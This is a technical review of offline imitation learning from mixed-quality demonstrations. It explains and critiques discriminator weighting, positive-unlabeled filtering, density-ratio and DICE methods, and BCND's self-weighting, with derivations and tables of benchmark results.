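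DWBC's experiments contain the second error. By Xu and colleagues' step counts, the true expert share in the pools combining expert and random data ranged from 0.3% on one HalfCheetah pool to 31% on one Walker2d pool, but the assumed share was always 50%. In the HalfCheetah pool with 9,000 expert steps, this assumption multiplies each confidence by 56, so any pair with a confidence above 1.6% should reach the maximum weight.

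### Thirty-six comparisons

Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on 36 datasets, 24 for simulated locomotion and 12 for tasks with a simulated robot hand. Twelve of the locomotion pools combined expert and random trajectories, and the hand pools combined expert trajectories with poor ones from a cloned policy. For both kinds of mixture, they moved 30%, 60% or 90% of the expert trajectories into the pool and kept the rest as the expert set. The other 12 locomotion datasets covered a range of skill. For these, the expert set was every second, fifth or tenth trajectory from the top 5% by return, and everything else went into the pool.

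Two of the baselines were plain behavioral cloning, one trained on the expert set and the other on the pool. ORIL learns a reward that separates the expert set from the pool, then uses that reward to train a policy by offline reinforcement learning. DemoDICE matches the expert's occupancy measure while keeping the policy close to the pool. The table gives average scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

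| Pool | Cloning the expert set | Cloning the pool | ORIL | DemoDICE | DWBC | DWBC best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and random, locomotion | 48 | 10 | 27 | 39 | 69 | 11 of 12 |
| Range of skill, locomotion | 46 | 43 | 58 | 9 | 57 | 5 of 12 |
| Expert and cloned, robot hand | 44 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 53 | 10 of 12 |

The paper says that DWBC was best on 27 of the 36 datasets, but its results table shows 26, including a tie with DemoDICE on Walker2d. DWBC's advantage is clear when the pool combines good data with very poor data, but not when it contains a range of skill. *Value from Observations* (2025) notes that a sharp split makes the two kinds of data easier for the discriminator to separate, and that earlier work commonly used such pools for evaluation.

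The next table shows individual scores with the smallest expert sets. In the "90%" rows, 90% of the expert data went into the pool, and in the "tenth" rows, every tenth top trajectory formed the expert set.

| Dataset | Cloning the expert set | Cloning the pool | ORIL | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 90% | 24.2 | 2.3 | 59.5 | 86.7 |
| Walker2d, 90% | 45.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 90.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 90% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
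| Ant, 90% | 11.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 25.7 |
| Pen, 90% | 40.5 | 13.2 | 2.9 | 93.4 |
| Hammer, 90% | 18.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 14.2 |
| Hopper, tenth | 55.2 | 16.3 | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| HalfCheetah, tenth | 14.9 | 33.0 | 26.1 | 27.8 |
| Walker2d, tenth | 25.9 | 43.9 | 56.4 | 49.5 |
| Ant, tenth | 53.4 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 70.5 |

On Hopper with 90% of the expert data in the pool, the expert set was a single trajectory. DWBC scored 86.7, while cloning that trajectory scored 24.2. Expert steps made up 29% of that pool and 31% of the Walker2d pool, but only 0.9% of the HalfCheetah pool, where DWBC barely improved on a random policy. This result is consistent with the narrow range of the weights. On the HalfCheetah pool with demonstrations of varying skill, cloning the whole pool without weighting scored 33.0, compared with 27.8 for DWBC.

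A few results don't fit this pattern. With 30% of the expert data in the pool, DWBC scored 43.9 on HalfCheetah, while cloning the expert set scored 24.8. The pool contained three expert trajectories, which at maximum weight would add less than 2% to the weight on expert behaviour, so the gain must have come mostly from something else. Perhaps the random data discouraged the policy from memorising the expert set. Xu and colleagues report no test that would settle this. DWBC trailed by the most on the door-opening task, again with 30% of the expert data in the pool, scoring 5.2 against 31.0 for cloning the expert set.

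DWBC also trains faster than DemoDICE and ORIL. Training for 500,000 steps on the same type of processor took 52 minutes for plain cloning, 1 hour 44 minutes for DWBC, 3 hours 40 minutes for DemoDICE and 8 hours 40 minutes for ORIL. On the pools with a range of skill, DWBC roughly equalled ORIL's average score in a fifth of the time.

### Filtering in rounds

PUBC, a 2023 method by Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, also starts with a few expert examples, but it filters the pool instead of weighting it and needs no assumed share. It creates negatives by mismatching states and actions, for example by pairing an expert's state with an action from elsewhere in the pool. Three classifiers learn to tell these from the expert's real pairs, score every trajectory in the pool by their average output on it, and vote on which trajectories to accept. The accepted trajectories replace the original positives,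 and the process repeats until the selection changes by less than 2%. Plain cloning then trains the policy on the selected trajectories.

The rounds matter because the first classifier is too conservative. In recordings of a real robot lifting a cube, the expert produced half of the 2,395 trajectories.

| Round | Expert trajectories accepted, of 1,198 | Other trajectories accepted, of 1,197 |
|---|---|---|
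| 1 | 200 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,005 | 97 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 37 |
| 4 | 1,194 | 9 |

PUBC finds a dip in the distribution of scores and accepts everything above it. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead, the classifiers failed completely on both real-robot tasks. They also failed on lifting when the expert examples made up only 0.1% of the pool, although 0.4% was enough. On the robot tasks, the expert examples were the trajectories with the highest returns, so choosing them required a reward.

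Across 12 datasets, PUBC classified 99.6% of trajectories correctly, while two standard positive-unlabeled methods averaged 89.7% and 88.3%. The comparison is unfair to the standard methods because they assumed an expert share of 0.4%, the size of the expert set relative to the pool. The true share in the robot recordings was about 50%. By the formula above, even a trajectory that certainly came from the expert should then get an output of only 0.008. The standard methods looked for a dip in the scores instead of using a fixed threshold, which would have reduced the effect of this error, but neither was tested with the correct share.

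The comparison with DWBC is fairer, because DWBC's assumed share of 0.5 was about right for most of these datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, PUBC averaged 0.81 over the same 12 datasets, and DWBC, the best baseline, averaged 0.73. On lifting with the real robot, PUBC scored 0.65, DWBC 0.54 and plain cloning 0.31. DWBC scored slightly higher than PUBC, 0.80 to 0.79, on one Ant dataset that combined data from an expert and a weaker policy.

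Some of these datasets combined two experts of similar skill but different habits, only one of whom counted as positive. PUBC distinguished them with at least 99% accuracy, so it was detecting whose behaviour a trajectory resembled rather than how good it was. Fan and colleagues criticise resemblance-based weighting because it gives small weights to good demonstrations that differ from the expert's usual behaviour. In PUBC's tests, however, discarding the second expert's trajectories helped. On Humanoid, cloning both experts scored 0.69 and cloning only the selected trajectories scored 0.85, probably because a policy that averages two styles of walking performs neither well.

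### Finding safe negatives first

*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) introduces TAILO, a method that needs the expert's states but not the expert's actions. TAILO trains two discriminators, the first with the positive-unlabeled loss, Kiryo and colleagues' clamp and an assumed positive share of 0.2. (The published formula applies the clamp with the wrong sign, presumably a slip.) It then takes the 80% of trajectories with the lowest average scores as "safe negatives" and trains the second discriminator to separate them from the expert's states. This second step is usually ordinary classification, because the safe negatives should contain few good trajectories.

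The first discriminator only has to rank the trajectories roughly correctly. Assuming the wrong share changes all the outputs but mostly preserves their order, which may explain why Yan and colleagues found that performance hardly depended on the assumed share. In the main locomotion tests, the true share was about 4%, not 20%.

TAILO's weights also look ahead. The weight of a step is

$$w=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\left(\frac{d_j}{1-d_j}\right)^{1.25},$$

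where d_j is the second discriminator's output for the state j steps later, and γ is a discount factor, usually 0.998. A state 300 steps ahead still counts for more than half as much as the current one. The opening of a run therefore gets a high weight if the run later reaches expert-like states, even when all openings look the same. DWBC uses the policy's log-probability for the same problem. TAILO also separates good from bad much more sharply: for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the terms in the sum differ by a factor of 243, compared with 9 for DWBC's weights.

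In the locomotion tests with few expert trajectories in the pool, TAILO beat all its main baselines. In separate comparisons, DWBC performed poorly even with access to the expert's actions. Xu and colleagues have since added a script for a similar setting to the DWBC code. It uses one expert trajectory and a pool of 200 expert and 2,000 random ones, but the code's documentation gives no results for it.

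Safe negatives seem to be the least important of TAILO's changes. When Yan and colleagues replaced each of its differences from ORIL in turn, returning to ORIL's simpler positive-unlabeled loss reduced performance the least. Getting the policy by weighted cloning instead of reinforcement learning mattered most. Looking ahead was also essential, as weights based only on the current state performed much worse. Dropping positive-unlabeled learning altogether greatly reduced performance in some settings. Without a penalty to keep it smooth, the discriminator overfitted severely, which is the memorisation problem that the positive-unlabeled loss does not solve.

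### Variants from 2026

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, argue that the discriminator is biased when the expert set is tiny and the pool is huge. Their method, RAIL, makes a separate estimate of how common each pair is in the two sets by cloning one policy from each set and grouping similar states into clusters. A penalty then pulls the discriminator's output towards the ratio these estimates imply. With a million pairs in the pool, their discriminator learned faster and more steadily than one without the penalty, especially when expert data were scarce. RAIL uses density ratios as weights instead of DWBC's formula.

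LEOS-IL, a method from Pan and colleagues, needs neither the assumed share nor the expert set. It requires a record of which demonstrator produced each pair, and it estimates a separate expert share for each demonstrator. If two demonstrators contribute equal amounts of data and have expert shares of 0.8 and 0.2, a pair that only good behaviour produces came from the first demonstrator with probability 0.8, and a pair that only bad behaviour produces came from the first with probability 0.2. The output of a classifier that predicts the demonstrator therefore also indicates the confidence. If the two shares were equal, the classifier would always output 0.5, which would give no information about confidence.

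The shares aren't known, so LEOS-IL begins with random ones and alternates between training the classifier and updating the shares. Nothing in the data distinguishes the good behaviour from the bad one, because swapping the two labels, along with their shares, explains the recordings equally well. An expert therefore has to judge at least one example. The update is crude because it sets each demonstrator's share to the fraction of their pairs with a confidence above 0.5. If all of someone's pairs had a confidence of 0.6, the estimated share would be 1 instead of 0.6.

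LEOS-IL then uses the confidence as a reward and trains the policy by interaction with the environment, so it loses DWBC's main advantage, which is learning without such interaction. Pan and colleagues report that LEOS-IL performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal part of the data, even when every demonstrator's expert share was between 5% and 15%.

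## When weighted extra data beats expert data alone

DWBC did well on some pools and poorly on others, and its derivation gives no way to predict which. *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory, for a simplified setting, of when adding an easily collected pool of mixed quality to a few expert demonstrations produces a better policy than the expert demonstrations alone. Adding the pool without weights can make the policy worse, and no amount of data fixes this. Weights can prevent the harm, but they provably improve on the expert demonstrations alone only under demanding conditions.

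### Cloning everything without weights

The theory is about the imitation gap, which is the expert's average return minus the learner's. A run has a fixed number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. For a policy cloned from the expert set alone, the gap is at most a constant times

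$$\frac{\text{states}\times\text{steps}^2}{\text{expert trajectories}}.$$

When there are more states, the demonstrations may miss more of them. The number of steps is squared because a longer run has more chances for a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil more of the later steps.

For a policy cloned from the expert set and the pool together, the corresponding bound is

$$(1-\text{expert set's share})\times(\text{expert's return}-\text{pool's return})+\frac{\text{states}\times\text{steps}^2\times\log(\text{all trajectories})}{\text{all trajectories}}.$$

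The second term is an estimation error like the one above, but its denominator includes every trajectory, so a large pool makes it small. The first term doesn't shrink, because a perfect copy of a mixture has the mixture's average return. If the expert's return is 100, the pool's is 60 and the expert set makes up 10% of the trajectories, the first term is 0.9 × (100 − 60) = 36 however many trajectories there are.

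Li and colleagues also construct a worst case, because an upper bound alone can't show that cloning the union does this badly. In it, the state never changes during a run, the expert always takes an action worth 1, and everyone in the pool takes one worth 0. When 10% of the union is expert data and a run lasts ten steps, the union policy scores about 1 out of 10. Cloning the expert set alone would score 10 from any starting state that set covers.

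The first version of the paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023), identifies two cases in which training on the union does no worse than training on expert data alone. If the pool comes from the expert's own policy, it is more expert data. If the pool never visits the expert's states, it neither helps nor hurts, because the two sources never contain different actions for the same state. The second case requires a tabular policy, since training a neural network on one state also changes its actions in similar states. Between these extremes, adding a slightly worse pool can still help if the expert set is tiny.

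### Weighting by the density ratio

Li and colleagues' weighted method is called ISW-BC, for importance-sampling-weighted behavioral cloning. Its ideal weight is

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\text{how common the pair is in the expert's behaviour}}{\text{how common it is in the union}}.$$

Weighting the union by this ratio gives the expert's distribution, as does weighting it by a correct confidence divided by the expert share. An ordinary discriminator can estimate the ratio if it is trained to output 1 for the expert set and 0 for the union. When the discriminator is optimal, its output d makes d/(1 − d) equal to the ratio, so outputs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give weights of 1, 3 and 9. Unlike DWBC's positive-unlabeled loss, this method requires no guess about the expert share.

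Suppose each trip passes one of two junctions, A or B, and left is the good turn at both. The expert passes A on 80% of trips and B on 20%, but the expert set has only five trips, all through A. The pool has 45 trips.

| Turn | Expert set | Pool | Share of union | Ideal w | w from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at A | 5 | 10 | 30% | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Right at A | 0 | 20 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
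| Left at B | 0 | 5 | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| Right at B | 0 | 10 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The ideal weights use the expert's true behavior, so a left turn at B gets 0.2/0.1 = 2. A discriminator that only counts examples gives every turn at B a weight of 0, because the expert data contains no visits to B. The policy then has no data with positive weight at B, so it picks a direction there at random.

| Training data | Left at A | Left at B | Good turns on the expert's trips |
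|---|---|---|---|
| Expert set only | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Union, unweighted | 43% | 33% | 41% |
| Union, w from counting | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Union, ideal w | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first and third rows are identical, and Li and colleagues prove that this always happens when the discriminator treats every pair separately. The weighted policy is then exactly the one cloned from the expert set, however large the pool is. This is an extreme case of the memorisation that DWBC is designed to avoid.

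### What the discriminator has to get right

The pool can help only if the discriminator generalises. Suppose the discriminator receives the direction of a turn but not the junction. Left turns make up all of the expert set and 40% of the union, so each gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and right turns get 0. The policy then turns left at both junctions and is always correct. But if the good turn at B had been a right turn, the same weights would still make the policy turn left there. Only 80% of its turns would be good, compared with 90% when training on the expert set alone.

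Li and colleagues rule out that failure by assumption in their theorem. The discriminator is a logistic model of fixed features, which are numbers describing each pair. They assume that a straight boundary in feature space separates the expert set and the pool's good pairs from the pool's bad pairs. No such boundary exists in the failed example, where "left" is good at one junction and bad at the other.

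Training must also end near that boundary, which it may not do because it labels the pool's good pairs as negatives along with the bad ones. The theorem therefore limits how far the trained parameters may be from the ideal ones. This limit depends on the margin between good and bad pairs, and nobody can check it without knowing which pairs are good. In Li and colleagues' small example, with two expert pairs, one good extra pair and one bad one, the parameters are at most 0.52 from the ideal, within the limit of 1. The trained discriminator implies a weight of 1.17 for the good extra pair and 0.61 for the bad one, although both had the same label.

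Under these conditions, some threshold separates the good pairs' weights from the bad ones'. After discarding everything below it, the imitation gap is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\text{states}\times\text{steps}^2}{\text{expert trajectories}+\text{pool trajectories}/\text{coverage ratio}}.$$

The coverage ratio is how often the expert visits a state divided by how often the pool's policy visits that state and takes the expert's action, measured at the state where this ratio is largest. If a fifth of the pool comes from the expert, the ratio is at most 5, and 1,000 pool trajectories are worth at least 200 expert ones. If the pool almost never takes the expert's action in even one state the expert visits, the ratio is huge and the gain guaranteed by the bound is close to zero.

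The proof depends entirely on the threshold to remove the bad pairs. Once they are gone, only the expert's action remains in each of the expert's states, so the sizes of the remaining weights don't matter. The theorem therefore supports hard filtering by density ratio but provides little evidence about soft weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold is hard to know in advance, and in their experiments they set it to zero, which keeps every pair. If the two extra pairs from their example were competing actions in the same state, a policy trained without filtering would take the bad action 34% of the time.

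They also offer no method for finding suitable features. Under the theorem, a pool action counts as good only if it is the expert's action in a state the expert visits, so a skilful recovery from a mistake the expert never makes would count as bad. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) makes much the same objection to resemblance-based selection as Fan and colleagues do.

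### Tests with little expert data

For four MuJoCo tasks, Li and colleagues used one expert trajectory and two kinds of pool. The replay pool had a million pairs saved while the expert was learning, many of them already near expert level. The noisy pool had ten clean expert trajectories and five with their recorded actions replaced by random ones. They built similar pools for five Atari games. A third test was image classification, with one style of picture (such as sketches) as the expert set and five other styles as the pool. The table gives accuracy for the image test and average scores for the others, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

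| Test | Expert set only | Union | DemoDICE | DWBC | ISW-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, replay | 38 | 92 | 94 | 44 | 94 |
| MuJoCo, noisy | 38 | 35 | 49 | 62 | 69 |
| Atari, replay | 32 | 50 | 48 | 7 | 50 |
| Atari, noisy | 32 | 27 | 31 | 16 | 36 |
| Images | 84.1 | 83.6 | – | 84.8 | 85.2 |

On the replay pools, nearly all the improvement came from having more data, and the weights added two points at most. The weights mattered on the noisy pools, as the theory predicts. On those pools, cloning the union lowered average performance on MuJoCo slightly, but the effect varied widely by task. The return rose from 931 to 5,561 on HalfCheetah and fell from 2,468 to 558 on Hopper. ISW-BC beat DWBC overall, but DWBC did better on Ant and Hopper.

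The comparison doesn't include a policy cloned from all 11 clean trajectories, which would have shown how much of the noisy pool's value the weights recovered. The bounds are too loose to estimate this. With one trajectory of about 1,000 steps, the expert-only bound is hundreds of times the highest possible return, even for a task with a single state.

The image test is a poor check on the theory, though Li and colleagues present it as one. Every picture in the pool has a correct label, and correct labels can't cause errors in a table policy. The half-point loss from the union must come from something the theory leaves out, perhaps the difficulty of fitting six styles with one small network.

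The discriminator's design mattered a good deal. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that a gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's output smooth, was crucial. On Atari, a discriminator that reused the policy network's image features did better than one with its own image network. One hidden layer worked best with the replay pools and three with the noisy pools, and they say they have no good explanation for the difference.

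### Correcting how often states are visited

The density ratio is the product of two simpler ones:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\text{expert's visits to }s}{\text{union's visits to }s}\times\frac{\text{expert's probability of }a\text{ in }s}{\text{union's probability of }a\text{ in }s}.$$

For a tabular policy, the first factor makes no difference wherever it is positive, because it multiplies every weight in a state by the same number. But if a neural network trains on states the expert would never enter, what it learns there affects its behaviour in other states.

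ISW-BC estimates the product from single pairs and ignores how one state leads to another. DICE methods (for "distribution correction estimation") add the rule that visits must balance: a policy reaches a state only by starting there or arriving from another state. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, use this with a few expert demonstrations and a mixed pool. They choose the occupancy measure that obeys the rule and minimises

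$$\text{divergence from the expert}+\text{strength}\times\text{divergence from the union}.$$

The weight of a pair is its frequency in the chosen occupancy measure divided by its frequency in the union. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem to a direct convex optimisation, which is much more stable to train than an adversarial method.

The second divergence keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, but Li and colleagues object that it biases the weights even with unlimited data. For example, if the expert goes left 90% of the time at a single decision and the union 50%, the DemoDICE solution with a strength of 1 goes left 75% of the time. However, this bias requires an expert whose actions vary, which weakens the objection. If the expert always takes the same action in each state, as Li and colleagues' own theory assumes, any other action makes the first divergence infinite, so the exact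 solution is the expert's behaviour. Estimated ratios are never exactly zero, so some pull towards the union probably remains in practice.

*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) also argues that staying close to the pool is too conservative when most of the pool is bad. Its method, RelaxDICE, loosens this constraint. It gained over 30% on average across 22 settings with highly suboptimal pools.

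### Errors in the learned ratios

DICE methods can also learn from recorded rewards instead of expert demonstrations. *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic error in that setting. Its first experiment did use an extra expert dataset, and cloning with d/(1 − d) weights and a threshold beat leading offline reinforcement learning methods on average. Those methods did not have the expert data, but the result suggested that weighted cloning would perform very well with a good enough ratio.

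Existing reward-based methods don't learn that ratio. To keep training stable, many hold the next state's value fixed while they adjust the current state's. Xu, Li and colleagues show that this forces the weights in every state to average 1, however bad the state is, so these methods learn only the action ratio, the second factor of the product above.

The advantage-based weights behind WGAIL had the same problem because they did not change the traffic on the two roads beyond the junction. When 40% of people turn left, a policy that always turns left has action ratios of 1/0.4 = 2.5 for a left turn, 0 for a right turn and 1 on both roads, where the correct weights are 2.5 on the left road and 0 on the right.

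Their method, IDRL (iterative dual reinforcement learning), corrects this in a second step. It holds the action ratios fixed, uses the balance rule to estimate how often the improved policy would visit each state, and multiplies the two to get each step's weight. It then deletes every step with a weight of zero and repeats the procedure on the remaining data. Each round keeps the policy close to a better dataset than the last. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that the value of the retained data never falls between rounds, though cloning from less data increases the estimation error.

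Filtering by action ratios would cause errors here because it can remove a step from the middle of a trajectory. The step before it then has no recorded successor from which to learn its value, so the learner tends to overestimate that value. The table compares versions of IDRL on standard offline datasets, including Antmaze (maze navigation) and Kitchen (robot manipulation).

| Version | MuJoCo | Antmaze | Kitchen |
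|---|---|---|---|
| Full IDRL | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| One round only | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Filtering by action ratios | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |

The correction alone may not help much. SQL, an earlier method that uses action ratios and doesn't filter, averages about 83 on the same MuJoCo datasets, 72 on Antmaze and 72 on Kitchen, better than one round of IDRL on all three. The gain comes from repeated filtering, and correct state ratios seem to matter mainly because they make that filtering safe. The extra rounds lengthen training, and Xu, Li and colleagues warn that IDRL may generalise poorly from small datasets. IDRL also needs a recorded reward for every step, which most collections of demonstrations don't have.

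## Weighting data by the learner's own likelihood

DWBC and ISW-BC need a few expert demonstrations, and IDRL needs recorded rewards. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* introduces BCND, which needs only the mixed pool, without scores, rankings or interaction with the environment. BCND trains a policy on the pool by behavioral cloning, then repeatedly retrains it with each action weighted by the probability that the previous policy gave it. Each round gives more influence to actions that demonstrators often take in a state, which improves the policy if those actions are good and worsens it if they aren't.

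### Five rounds of five clones

Sasaki and Yamashina use the following procedure:

1. Give every state-action pair a weight of 1, and split the pool into five separate parts.
2. Train a new policy on each part with the weighted cloning loss.
3. Average the five policies' probabilities to form an ensemble policy.
4. Replace each pair's weight with the ensemble's probability for the recorded action, w(s,a) = π_old(a|s), and return to step 2.

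Sasaki and Yamashina stop after five rounds. Each round starts with fresh networks, so only the weights pass from one round to the next. The first round is plain cloning, because all its weights are 1. The procedure trains 25 policies, and they estimate that it takes 25 times as much computation as plain cloning.

To see what the rounds do, take a single state with a few possible actions, and let p(a) be the fraction of demonstrators who chose action a there. Since weighted cloning gives each action its share of the total weight, round n produces

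$$\pi_n(a)\;\propto\;p(a)\times\pi_{n-1}(a).$$

The first round gives π₁ = p, so the second gives a policy proportional to p², the third to p³, and in general

$$\pi_n(a)=\frac{p(a)^n}{\sum_b p(b)^n}.$$

With two actions, each round multiplies the odds by the same factor. If 60% of demonstrators choose the good action, its odds are 1.5 to 1 after one round and 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, after five.

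| Good action's share of the data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 23% | 16% | 12% |

The second row shows the junction from the first section, where only four of ten people made the good turn. WGAIL's idealised updates also made the good turn less likely there, but its probability levelled off at 31%. With BCND it would keep falling, and with unlimited rounds BCND would always take the most common action.

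The good action doesn't need a majority, though. Suppose 40% of demonstrators choose it and the rest split among three wrong actions, at 20% each. After five rounds, the good action has a probability of 91%. The wrong actions fade because each is less common than the good one, so an error that many demonstrators repeat can still win.

### When two actions are equally good

Sharpening also breaks ties between equally good behaviours. Suppose passing an obstacle on the left or the right is equally good, and demonstrators choose each side half the time. Ten recordings will split exactly five and five only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise the split is at least six to four, which five rounds of sharpening turn into at least 88 to 12. Another ten recordings could easily favour the other side. Even with 100 recordings, a split of 55 to 45 is unremarkable, and five rounds turn it into 73 to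 27.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where small differences in probability between equally correct solutions grow until one dominates. The model in that setting also generates its own training samples, whereas BCND trains on fixed data for a fixed number of rounds, which limits the effect.

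Losing one of two good routes may do no harm, but some behaviour depends on a mix of actions. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a policy cloned from human pilots who controlled their thrust by firing the main engine on only some steps (42.3% of steps in the successful demonstrations). The policy averaged +185.6 when it sampled actions from its own probabilities, but −190.2 when it always took the most likely action, because a firing probability of 0.55 then meant firing on every step. Five rounds of BCND would raise 0.55 to 0.73, moving the policy part of the way to the same failure.

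The power formula assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. For continuous actions, each BCND policy is a Gaussian, which has a single peak. Suppose 60% of demonstrators take the action 0, which is correct, and 40% take the action 1. A Gaussian fitted to that state alone first centres on 0.40, an action nobody took. The next four rounds move the centre to 0.31, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.01. Sasaki and Yamashina compare this to the mean-shift algorithm, which finds a peak in the data by repeatedly averaging the points around its current position. With a split of 52 to 48, however, the centre only moves from 0.48 to 0.40 in five rounds, which is still a compromise between the two actions.

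They attribute part of the movement to a "mode-seeking" property of the divergence that cloning minimises. This seems backwards, because that divergence makes a policy cover all the recorded actions, which is why the first Gaussian sits between the two groups. The movement towards the larger group comes from the weights.

### Rare errors, in every state alike

Sasaki and Yamashina make four assumptions:

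- The expert's policy earns at least as much as any other policy, even in states that another policy chose to visit, and it earns the most in the states it reaches itself.
- At each step, the demonstrator departs from the expert's policy with a small probability that doesn't depend on the state.
- After the first error in a run, the expected reward per step is at least zero.
- The demonstrator's expected reward per step never rises as a run goes on.

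From these they derive a lower bound on the return of a cloned policy. It is the return the policy would earn if it always faced the demonstrators' states, multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\text{steps}}\sum_{t=0}^{\text{steps}-1}(1-\text{error rate})^t,$$

which is the average chance, over the run, that no error has happened yet. For a run of 1,000 steps, the factor is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.63 at 0.1%. Even rare errors are therefore worth removing. But the bound treats everything after the first error as worthless, so it may be far too pessimistic, and no theorem shows that BCND actually reaches the lower error rate.

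The second assumption is the one most likely to fail, because people make more mistakes where a task is hard. Suppose 90% of the data comes from easy states, where 10% of actions are wrong, and 10% comes from a hard state, where 60% are wrong. Only 15% of all the actions are wrong. But with two possible actions in each state, five rounds raise the error rate in the hard state from 60% to 88%, while almost eliminating errors in the easy states. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that real error rates often depend on the state, and leave that case to future work.

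"Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations" (BCND) also lists three limitations. The method requires a lot of computation, compounding errors remain unless there are enough demonstrations, and the policy will imitate the wrong behaviour if errors are frequent enough, or similar enough to each other, to form the main peak in the data. Consistent with the third limitation, BCND has scored near zero on pools of demonstrations with little expert data. The same bias towards what is already likely arises when the weight is applied to a language model's tokens.

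### Results with artificial errors

For their main tests on four MuJoCo tasks, Sasaki and Yamashina trained an expert by reinforcement learning and replaced some of its actions with errors. The errors were uniformly random actions, actions scattered around the expert's choice, or a constant action of 0. The table gives scores for 50,000 state-action pairs with random errors, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

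| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clone | 0.149 | 0.305 | 0.258 | 0.071 | 0.196 |
| Ensemble of five clones | 0.664 | 0.459 | 0.352 | 0.279 | 0.438 |
| Weighting with one policy | 0.272 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.281 | 0.366 |
| Weighting with an ensemble (BCND) | 0.995 | 1.058 | 0.573 | 0.364 | 0.747 |

Weighting added 0.17 to the average for one policy and 0.31 for an ensemble, so weighting and ensembling work better together. This is probably because a single policy's mistakes go straight into the next round's weights, while averaging five policies cancels some of them. A single policy trained with weights from an ensemble averaged 0.654, compared with 0.366 when the weights came from one policy, which supports this explanation.

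BCND matched the expert on Ant and HalfCheetah but performed much worse than the expert on Hopper and Walker2d. At an error rate of 30%, adding more pairs raised BCND's performance to the expert's level but barely improved the unweighted ensemble. Constant errors gave worse results than the other two kinds, as the derivation predicts, because they concentrate on one action.

Another experiment compared BCND with methods that practise in the environment, some of which also use labels. The pool had 200,000 pairs, 10,000 collected at each error rate from 5% to 100% in steps of five points.

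| Method | Labels | Practice | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCND | None | No | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 2IWIL | Confidence scores | Yes | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| IC-GAIL | Confidence scores | Yes | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| T-REX | Rankings | Yes | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

Plain GAIL scored about 0 on Ant and Hopper. BCND matched the expert on all three tasks, even though the average error rate in this pool was 52.5%. It could do so because the errors were uniformly random, so no single wrong action was common. The result is impressive for a method that uses no labels or practice, but it is weak evidence of how BCND would handle human mistakes, which tend to repeat.

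The comparison with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL is also hard to interpret. Sasaki and Yamashina say they gave a confidence of 1 to data collected at an error rate of zero and 0 to everything else, yet the lowest rate they list is 5%.

### Two classifiers that label for each other

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) also does without labels, but its method, RIL-Co, learns by acting in the environment and used 20 million environment steps in the paper's tests. RIL-Co addresses a problem with GAIL on mixed data. Once the learner behaves better than the pool of demonstrations, the discriminator associates good behaviour with the learner and bad behaviour with the demonstrations, so it rewards the learner for getting worse.

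RIL-Co's classifier separates the pool from a blend that is half learner data and half non-expert demonstrations. Its loss ℓ is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same number. Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that the learner's behaviour is itself a mixture of expert and non-expert behaviour, and show that the classifier's risk then equals

$$\left(\text{pool's expert share}-\tfrac12\times\text{learner's expert share}\right)\times R_{\text{expert vs. non-expert}}$$

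plus a term that the classifier can't affect. R is the risk of a classifier that separates expert from non-expert behaviour using correct labels. As long as the bracket is positive, the best classifier is the same as if someone had labelled the data. The learner's expert share can't exceed 1, so the bracket stays positive whenever more than half of the pool is expert.

Suppose the pool is 60% expert and the learner's behaviour is 80% expert. The bracket is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Without the non-expert half of the blend, it would be 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the classifier would favour bad behaviour.

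The non-expert demonstrations are unlabeled, so RIL-Co has to infer which ones they are. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains one classifier on each. Each classifier picks out the demonstrations in its own half that look least expert, and the other classifier uses them as non-expert examples. This form of co-training is meant to stop a classifier from reinforcing its own mistakes. BCND has no comparable safeguard, since its ensemble is trained on the same data that it weights.

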